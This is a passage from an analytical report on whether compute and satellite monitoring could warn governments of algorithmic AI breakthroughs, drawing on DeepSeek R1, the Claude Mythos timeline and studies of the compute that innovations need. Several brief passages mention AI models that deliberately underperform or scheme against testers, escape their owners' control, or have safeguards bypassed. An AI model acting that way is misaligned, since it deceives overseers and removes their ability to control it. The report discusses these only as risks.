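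*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, compares the model with OpenAI's o1, the leading American reasoning model, which R1 was meant to match. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2 for o1, and the two were about equal on competitive programming. R1 was weaker on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and far weaker on a test of factual knowledge (30.1 against 47.0).

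Very little of this was secret before January. DeepSeek had published a good deal about its chips, its methods and its progress:

- In August 2024, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, an earlier generation than the H100, and explained how its builders had roughly halved the construction cost.
- On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online for anyone to try. It claimed results on two mathematics tests at the level of o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, and promised to release the model openly.
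- In December, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the recipe for the model on which R1 is based. It said that the main training run had used 2,048 H800 chips for less than two months, and put the cost of the full training at $5.576 million.

People outside the company noticed the preview. In *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the same day, the poster wrote that they had believed Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think. DeepSeek's own preview therefore gave an attentive government about two months' notice of R1.

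The $5.576 million figure did much to make R1 look like a breakthrough achieved with almost no hardware. Heim and Huang point out that it excludes staff, data, buildings and all the experiments before the final run. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Heim and Huang mention reports of 50,000 H800s. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware thus differed by a factor of more than two, even though the whole industry was examining the company by then.

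That uncertainty has ordinary causes. Gregory Allen told Congress that American companies could legally sell H800s to China for about a year, and that nobody has precise sales figures. He also said DeepSeek might not be candid about H100s, because they have never been legal to buy in China. According to SemiAnalysis, the chips were somewhat spread out across locations, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it.

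Turning V3 into R1 took far less compute than any of these figures suggest. An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to produce a first reasoning model and about 80 more to produce R1 itself. Including some work on the training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a model about a twentieth of the size, using A100s. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, the company's H800s and H100s together could supply 147,000 chip-hours in less than eight hours.

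Satellites would not have detected this, because a cluster of 512 chips uses about half a megawatt, a twentieth of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliably visible. Arnold's example is stronger in this respect than he knew when he wrote. He stressed how little R1 had cost compared with American models, but the decisive step took only a twentieth of the compute that went into V3.

### Who was surprised, and by what

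Accounts differ on who was surprised by DeepSeek's R1. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", as did many leading American developers. Amy Zegart, who studies technology and national security, said in a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that R1 had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, said she had met representatives of American AI companies who were also unsurprised.

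OpenAI's experience may explain some of the disagreement. The Washington Times reports that Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with national security officials, told a conference that OpenAI had briefed the government before releasing its first reasoning model. The company thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in five months, as the forecast allowed, but OpenAI was shocked that the first laboratory to do so was Chinese. It had misjudged who could use the method.

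The Cipher Brief blames a lack of attention. Chinese media had run admiring profiles of DeepSeek since its founding in 2023. Analysts could also have found it by following Chinese policy, since its home city of Hangzhou offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. The article acknowledges that these signs are easier to see in hindsight, and that outsiders cannot tell whether analysts missed DeepSeek or warned about it and got no response, because most intelligence work is classified.

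On the public evidence, people failed to pay attention, and compute monitoring was never properly tested. A government could try DeepSeek's model on a website, so it did not need satellites to learn about it. If DeepSeek had kept quiet, monitors would not have known about R1, because the training run was too small to detect. They would still have had reason to watch the company. Heim and Huang describe its A100 cluster as the first of its size in Asia, and think DeepSeek may have needed that many chips to discover, by trial and error, how to manage with fewer. This fits the weaker claim that compute monitoring can identify who is able to exploit a breakthrough.

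The DeepSeek case is much weaker evidence that a rival could leap past the frontier unseen. Zegart calls it a "near miss" and stresses that DeepSeek replicated something it already knew to be possible. That knowledge saves a follower a great deal of searching. Governments can also infer from the leader's release that others will soon try to do the same. A state that made the original discovery in secret would give no such signal. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise treats the company's efficiency gains as part of a predictable industry trend, and Heim and Huang say the low compute behind V3 should have surprised nobody.

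Fast followers can still matter for security because a government that relies on staying ahead needs to know when its lead is about to disappear. The lead in reasoning models lasted about five months. The leader could regain some ground by applying the same efficiency gains to its larger fleet of chips, but the follower would still have the capability.

DeepSeek's later record supports the follower reading. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the company's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. It found that the gap between the two countries' best public models has tended to be about that long. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was comparable to American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate differed partly because it used non-public tests, which it could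 run since DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to use.

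## The view that late warning is enough because power follows slowly

Some people think a warning that comes after an algorithmic breakthrough can still be in time. They argue that a model in a laboratory does little to change the balance of power until someone turns it into weapons, trained forces or a richer economy. If that takes years, a government that learns of the breakthrough six months late still has most of the time it needs. People who argue about whether compute monitoring would reveal a breakthrough usually assume instead that any warning after it is too late.

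Lead time ends when a development becomes dangerous, which may be long after it first exists. Call the interval between the two the conversion time. Late warning is enough when

delay in detection + response time < conversion time

Suppose a rival needs five years to build forces around a new model. A government that takes one year to find out and two more to respond has two years to spare. If the rival needs only six weeks, it will finish before the same government finds out. People who disagree about whether late warning is enough often have different capabilities in mind, and some capabilities turn into power much faster than others.

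### Why conversion might be slow

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general argument that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change, even though they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. For example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

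The medical example applies fairly well to armed forces, which also buy equipment slowly and spend years training people to use it, but less well in an emergency. Drug trials are slow partly because of regulation that a government could relax, and Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make drug testing faster. A state that expected to lose a war, or saw a chance to win one, could cut its testing and procurement rules much further than a health ministry would.

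*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, applies a similar argument to the United States and China. Stokes assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and asks what it would do for its owner. He thinks it would not automatically bring dominance. The owner would have to find specific, valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. He sees five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of all this. These would probably work at very different speeds, since economic growth takes years to change a balance of power, while an AI that escaped its owner's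 control could do harm quickly, perhaps to the owner first.

Stokes also notes that AGI may not arrive at an identifiable moment, and that outsiders may be unable to observe its arrival. A government relying on late warning could then let years of conversion time pass without knowing that they had begun. He wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which should reduce this risk. He also wants it to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, which makes sense only if a state that has fallen behind still has time to recover.

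The military side of the argument comes from the political scientist Weisiger (2025), who thinks, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, that war limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. Opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even the best plan is a gamble. They disperse, take cover and give up territory to gain time, and even the cleverest attacker would take heavy losses breaking through a well-prepared defence. If one side gains an advantage, the other looks for a way to cancel it, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones. An army that used AGI well would still lose equipment, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced the losses.

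His example of a gamble is the German attack on France in 1940, which the Allies could have cut off if they had understood it sooner. They didn't, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. Armies do adapt to new methods, but an army that meets one without warning may be beaten before it can adapt.

### From a model to a military effect

*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes AGI as information technology, which has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a water plant. For some uses, such as cyberattacks, that hardware already exists and belongs to the enemy. The table compares what a state would have to do to use the same model for a new kind of cyberattack and for a new kind of drone force.

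| Step | New cyberattack | New drone force |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the model can do | Software only | Software only |
| Turn it into a tool or design | Software only | Software for the design, workshops for prototypes |
| Test the result | Mostly software, on copies of the target's systems | Test ranges and repeated trials |
| Produce it in quantity | Copying files | Factories, parts and batteries |
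| Prepare people to use it | A small team of operators | Training and reorganising units |
| Keep it working as the enemy adapts | New code | New designs, retraining and replacing losses |

Almost everything in the cyber column is software, and the state could do most of it on computers it already has. The drone column contains the delays Weisiger and Stokes have in mind. Dumbacher adds other delays that could affect both columns. Testers must allow for a model that deliberately underperforms or schemes against them, and operators may trust the machine too readily.

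The slow steps are also the visible ones. A foreign government can photograph a new factory or a test flight and watch units exercise with new equipment, so a state building a drone force would give its rivals time and evidence that copying files would not. For physical weapons, then, ordinary military intelligence could supply the late warning even if compute monitoring had missed the breakthrough.

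The time it takes to turn a breakthrough into power also depends on which country makes it. Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that American missiles cost millions of dollars each and that manufacturers make only hundreds or thousands of each type a year. He thinks the United States has fallen far behind China and other countries in industries including drones, robots and batteries. If he is right, China could turn a new drone design into a large force sooner than the United States could, so American officials would have less time to act on a late warning than Chinese officials would.

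Some cases fall between the two columns. A state that already has a hundred thousand drones could load better software onto them, just as it could run a better training method on chips it already owns. It would still need trials and some retraining, but not a new factory. A rival that had counted the drones beforehand would know how much such an update could matter, but could not tell from the count whether the state had installed it.

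### The argument for a wonder weapon

The main counter-argument is that a breakthrough might produce a weapon so powerful that its owner could win before anyone adapted. Mitre (2025) put this idea to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Such a model might find and exploit enough weaknesses in an enemy's defences to allow a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back with a cyber attack of its own.

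Mitre presents this as a possibility. In the same testimony he also argues that power follows a breakthrough slowly. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than discovering it first. The two points are compatible because they concern different capabilities. A cyber strike needs few of the organisational changes that make adoption slow.

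Weisiger agrees that cyber operations are where AGI is most likely to do much better than people, but he doubts it would leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had strong reasons to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. Many critical systems are also disconnected from outside networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to cross that gap. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, did reach an isolated plant, probably on a portable drive. But someone had to carry it in, which is slow and risky if an attacker wants to hit thousands of targets on the same day.

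A stronger claim is that a state with the only superintelligence would quickly get decisive weapons of every kind. MIRI worries about one version of this, in which a developer reaches such a weapon in very little time, and Delaney thinks China would probably come to fear something similar. On this view, superintelligence would shorten every step in the table, for example by replacing trials with simulation and factory workers with robots. Kapoor and colleagues call the general outlook technological determinism and say it often ignores organisational and regulatory obstacles. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has specified the system's abilities and so nobody can show whether an obstacle would hold against it.

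Even some dramatic scenarios include a delay. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Marine Corps University, describes one in which China announces AGI in 2027, apparently after stealing and reverse-engineering American work. Societies that control such technology then make a century's worth of progress in several years, and advanced defence systems appear between 2028 and 2030. A government warned in 2027 would have some time to respond, though little by the usual standards of weapons procurement.

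Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons keep the core interests of nuclear states safe from any AI, because hiding a warhead is easier than finding one and a single successful retaliatory strike would be intolerable. Even a highly successful cyber strike would not change that if it left the missiles working. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite position. Deterrence requires each side's weapons to survive a first strike, so the question is whether better AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers. If existing satellites and sensors collect the necessary data, finding them might be largely a software problem, and the missiles to attack them already exist. If finding them requires new sensors at sea, a rival would have years to notice those sensors.

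A government that believes in wonder weapons may act dangerously even if such weapons are impossible. Mitre warns that a state's beliefs about what a rival's AGI can do could matter as much as what it actually does, and could lead the state to strike first. Weisiger expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about it. A late warning could therefore cause panic in a government that expects a wonder weapon, even if it would calm one that expects AI to add to military power slowly.

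### Claude Mythos as a test

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, comes closer than any other public case to the programmer in Mitre's example. In tests it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a long report on its abilities and risks, gives the first dates in the sequence:

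- On 24 February, Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff. Signs during training had worried the company enough that it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems.
- Before 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. It also briefed senior US officials, the Commerce Department and CISA, the agency responsible for defending American infrastructure against cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, which does not give the exact date.
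- On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and restricted it to selected partners, for defensive work.
- On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access, although some other agencies were using the model.
- On 7 and 8 May, Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).
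- On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone.
- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the order, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

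The government's most forceful action came 108 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model and 66 days after the public announcement. It was not a direct response to the April jump, since it did not apply to Mythos Preview. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

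How quickly the government responded therefore depended heavily on what it was trying to do. The order came three days after the date on the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Getting Mythos Preview to the people who defend American networks took much longer. As late as June, Defense One (2026) cited a report that CISA was about to get access, and noted that federal technology leaders had complained that they were not adequately briefed on how to use the model to look for flaws. A government can apparently forbid something in an afternoon, but it cannot order a foreign laboratory to switch off its model. Late warning is therefore useful against a foreign rival only if the government can also do the slower work of equipping its defenders.

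The best available estimate of rivals' progress comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Like CAISI, it puts Chinese models about eight months behind the frontier. If that lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, Chinese models would match it around early December. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy such a model widely by the end of the year, leaving the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. It also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, so the United States would have to keep strengthening its defences after that.

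Late warning thus had some value. But it came from the developer, an American company that chose to tell people, and not from satellites or chip counts. If a hostile state had built the model and kept quiet, it could have spent the 42 days between Anthropic's first internal use and its announcement breaking into foreign networks and leaving itself a way back in. The eight-month lag would not help the victims either, because it measures how long others take to catch up with the leader, and the hostile state would already have the capability.

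Mythos also fits Stokes's point that a new capability may have no clear date of arrival. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, got eight much smaller models to detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Detecting one flaw is much easier than finding and exploiting many without help, but his result suggests that part of the capability was available before April.

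### Where late warning is enough

Late warning should be enough for capabilities that change the balance of power through production and training. These include faster economic growth, new kinds of ship, missile or drone, and armies reorganised around AI. A government could learn of the underlying breakthrough a year late and still see the factories going up. The danger is that it would be complacent about what it saw. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, argues that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Its examples include the marine chronometer, a clock that inventors developed for merchant shipping but that soon put previously safe nations within reach of European navies. Those nations' rulers would have had little reason to see it as a military threat.

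Late warning is probably not enough for cyberattacks, or for secretly reading a rival's communications. The work is nearly all software, and a state gains most while its victims suspect nothing. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones, where it has done much worse. They do not apply this to security, but it is easy to check whether an attack program got into its target, so writing one belongs with the tasks on which AI improves fastest. Running a military campaign or governing conquered territory is open-ended. The argument that power follows slowly is therefore weakest for the capabilities that take the least work to turn into power.

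Software that improves weapons already in service falls in between, and the time available depends on how many of those weapons the rival has and how much retraining the upgrade requires. Biological weapons don't fit the table neatly, because the defender has to take most of the slow steps. IFP thinks attacks take less time and money to prepare than detection systems and medical countermeasures, so a government that waited for proof might spend the remaining time building factories of its own.

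Even if a breakthrough turns into power slowly, a government that learns of it late still has to catch up or find a counter. Chinese developers have typically taken eight months to catch up with American models, but they could often try the models they were following. After a secret breakthrough, catching up or finding a counter could take much longer, unless the government had prepared to steal the secret, as Stokes recommends.

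## How much compute algorithmic discoveries need

People who trust compute monitoring say that algorithmic breakthroughs take a lot of compute, while sceptics say they take very little. Both sides have evidence, because an innovation can need compute at three stages, in very different amounts. Researchers need some compute to find the idea. They, or someone else, must then confirm that it works in a large model, which can take much more. To profit from the idea, a developer has to train or run a model that does better than its rivals', which usually takes the most.

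An algorithm can take far less compute to discover than to use in a large model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak rate could repeat them in a little over a day. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which is also a Transformer, used roughly a hundred thousand times as much compute.

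### What it took to find 36 innovations

Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. He chose these two models because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. All 36 innovations concern pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. For each innovation, he added up the computing operations used for every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips.

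The table gives six of his estimates. The last column converts them into the time eight H100s would need at 40 per cent of their peak rate.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Negligible | Needs about 50 H100s at once, but only briefly |
| Transformer (2017) | Replaced older designs for language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
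| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the Transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | Just over 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data | 1.05 × 10²³ | About a year |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Uses only a few parts of a large model at a time | 1.2 × 10²³ | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | Nearly 4 years |

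Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can time a few steps instead of training a whole model to check that quality has not suffered. They may still need many chips, because most of these methods are for large clusters. A method for dividing training across a cluster has the largest hardware figure in the catalogue, equivalent to about 480 H100s. But Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, and most of those that took the most operations are among the other 13.

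He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have found under a legal limit on compute. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He thinks these figures exaggerate a cap's effect, since researchers could have used their allowance more carefully or run the chips for longer. He also concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough chips for such work.

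The second cap is the discouraging one for monitoring, because eight H100s draw about eight kilowatts and the smallest site that satellites can reliably spot draws more than a thousand times as much.

Among algorithmic innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, which is still a tenth of the number of chips that satellites can reliably detect.

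### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett counts only published experiments, and researchers mostly publish what worked, so his totals are a lower bound on the compute they used. The discoveries themselves might have needed less, because a team short of chips might have found the same thing with smaller experiments. Barnett also leaves out the earlier research that each paper drew on and the unpublished discoveries of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies work at the largest scales, and their unpublished discoveries may have taken far more compute than the published ones.

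Company spending suggests that the omissions are large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to training that did not directly produce a public model. The proportions look similar at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had recently gone public, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu write that before a final run, companies try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release.

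The 90 per cent figure shows that companies with ample compute use a lot of it when they search on many fronts at once. It does not prove that discovery needs that much, because we cannot tell from it how much they could have found with less. The figure also combines the search for ideas with the work of confirming them, and as Cunningham and colleagues note, outsiders do not know what the experimental compute is used for.

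Small tests can mislead, so a developer wants to confirm that an innovation works at scale before committing its best chips to one training run for months. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites research in which filtering poor text out of the training data improved models trained with little compute. The benefit shrank as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. An innovation can also look unimpressive in a small model and turn out to be valuable in a large one.

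Barnett says that confirming an idea at scale may often take much more compute than the original research, and that only some of the papers in his catalogue include such tests. According to the catalogue, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² operations to check a published method that trains models to fill gaps in text, and 1.7 × 10²³ to test its own version of multi-token prediction. The second figure is more than 4,000 times what the Transformer's inventors used, but only about a twentieth of what V3's final training run took. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 could have run the multi-token prediction test in two or three days.

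### Why the largest runs gain most

A developer's profit from an innovation depends on how much it cuts training costs. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to find the source of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised.

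The MIT team started with ablations on a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a modern model with its older version, train the model again and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well as before. Most components mattered little. A newer mathematical function inside the network gave a 1.17-fold gain, and changes to the training schedule gave less than 5 per cent. The largest individual gains were a little under twofold.

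The gains did not multiply either. Four changes that should together have given a 3.4-fold improvement gave only a 1.3-fold one. The MIT team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

At this small scale, the improvements the team tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, including the switch from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design to the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time. Adding published estimates for improvements the team had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a gap of about 290-fold between their total and the 22,000.

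Much of the gap closed when the team looked at larger runs. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. The avoidable part fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. When the two designs perform equally well, therefore,

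Transformer compute ∝ (LSTM compute)^(0.067/0.093) ≈ (LSTM compute)^0.72

The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute, grows as LSTM compute to the power 0.28, or about 3.6-fold for each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's budget. The team estimates the gain at 7.9-fold for runs of around 10¹⁵ operations, and at 29-fold and 77-fold for successively larger runs. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the team's figure for 2023 budgets, gives a 352-fold gain even for an early version of the Transformer.

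The other strongly scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla method of dividing a training budget between model size and data. The advice in 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into a larger model, but the Chinchilla paper found that developers should also have been adding much more data. At 2023 budgets, following the Chinchilla method gave a further 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. Improvements that help equally at any scale added only a 2.6-fold gain.

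These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The team therefore compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The 3,360-fold figure is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. The team suggests that better data, many small innovations or slight errors in its measured exponents could explain the difference.

The last possibility is serious because the test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and the 2023 compute budgets were about a hundred thousand times larger than those of the experiments. Even if the results at 10¹⁶ operations are exactly right, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain across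 that range, so the conclusion about scale is much safer than the figure of 3,360.

The MIT team may even have underestimated the effect of scale. They treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, as giving the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two later papers with higher estimates, one of about sevenfold at 10²² operations and the other of about twentyfold at 10²⁰. These estimates differ considerably, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute.

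At 10¹⁶ operations, the MIT team thinks a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only about a twentyfold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. For developers at the frontier, the improvement from algorithms was thousands of times. This is good evidence for the view that breakthroughs will favour developers with the most chips.

Some of what analysts call algorithmic progress is also visible in hardware, because the gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows with compute. If everyone knows about such an innovation, an observer who sees a rival add chips can estimate how much more the rival will gain from it. But an observer could count the same gain twice. The MIT team considers a series of Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but does not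 grow at all compared with an ordinary modern Transformer. An analyst who multiplied a rival's new chips by the 63 per cent rate would credit the rival with algorithmic discoveries that it might not have made.

A secret innovation is different, because an observer does not know to allow for it. Some innovations that are most useful at large scale can also be discovered in small experiments. The Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models, so a small team could have recognised its value. The Chinchilla study, by contrast, used about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer's experiments. According to Forethought, Chinchilla's way of dividing a compute budget between model size and training data performs about as well as the older way at 10²⁰ operations, so a team limited to runs of that size might have seen no reason to switch.

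### Whether developers found what they were looking for

An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, whose main subject is whether AI could speed up its own development, offers another explanation for the MIT result. They accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs. To show what that could mean in an extreme case, they write capability as

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The formula takes whichever of A and T is smaller. If algorithms improve until A is larger than T, further improvement does nothing until the developer gets more chips. In such a world, a state that made a secret discovery might have to expand its data centres before it could benefit, and monitors would see it doing so.

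But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. Training compute had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that got the most out of a small, fixed amount of compute. If developers faced a long-term shortage of chips, they might look for such methods and find them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett makes a similar point about his catalogue, which comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

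The explanation matters most for states that cannot buy all the chips they want. The historical record comes mainly from companies with growing budgets, whereas China's developers have faced export controls for years. Their incentives may therefore differ from those of companies with plenty of chips, and a monitor could be wrong to assume that a Chinese breakthrough would need large-scale compute because the Transformer did.

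There is some evidence that small runs can improve quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Many small developers can now afford to train a model to that level. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data are held fixed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first includes gains from changing the model's size and data, which is often how researchers save compute.

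Neither figure is enough to determine what a well-funded national programme would achieve if it spent years trying to get more out of the same chips, and it would be unwise to rely on such a programme failing.

### Gains after pretraining

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining, but many recent gains have come from post-training, the training that follows. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The MIT team left this out of their experiments, but they cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use much more compute when they run.

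Estimates of efficiency gains that try to cover the whole process are mostly higher than those for pretraining alone. Cunningham and colleagues list two, of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models by their test scores, which also reflect post-training. One of its methods gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to 50-fold. The method depends on knowing how much extra compute alone improves a model, and only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data to work that out. The paper assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, since it lacks the data to check.

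MIRI's much higher estimate also includes post-training. But it measures progress by developers who are catching up, so it is weak evidence of how much a developer at the frontier gains from a new idea.

No published measurement shows how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with scale. Forethought thinks it probably grows. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the solution, and several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain and says an experiment would be difficult, because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long process and any earlier step could affect the result. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be on unfamiliar kinds of problems, for which researchers have no agreed measure.

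DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1, which took only a twentieth of the compute used for V3, fits that pattern. A company that already had V3 needed little more compute to find the method, confirm it and benefit from it. Most of the necessary compute had gone into V3, which DeepSeek had already announced publicly.

A monitor could therefore keep a list of developers with strong base models and assume that each could use a new post-training method. The list would soon grow long, because DeepSeek and others let anyone download their models. Barnett thinks post-training innovations currently take less compute to develop than pretraining ones, but warns that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

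### What a monitor could see at each stage

Monitoring hardware would probably not reveal that researchers are finding a new idea. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue fit on a single eight-chip machine, and even the largest recorded cluster was far too small to detect by satellite. Outsiders know about all 36 innovations, 29 from companies and seven from universities, because the inventors published them. If a state stopped its researchers from publishing, its rivals would lose their best source of information about this stage, although the sudden silence might make them suspicious.

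The tests that confirm a discovery take more chips, but usually for only a few days. At a large known site, they would be a small part of the experiments that already use most of a developer's research compute. A cloud company's billing records might show a series of runs, each larger than the last, and an inspector who saw those records would learn that the developer was preparing something. But Denain and Wu describe testing at various sizes as a normal part of preparing any new model, so the pattern would not show that the developer had discovered anything unusual.

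A small developer might have to rent or buy chips to confirm an idea, which would give monitors a better chance of noticing. But a thousand H100s for a week would be a modest order for a cloud company, and the customer doesn't have to say what the chips are for.

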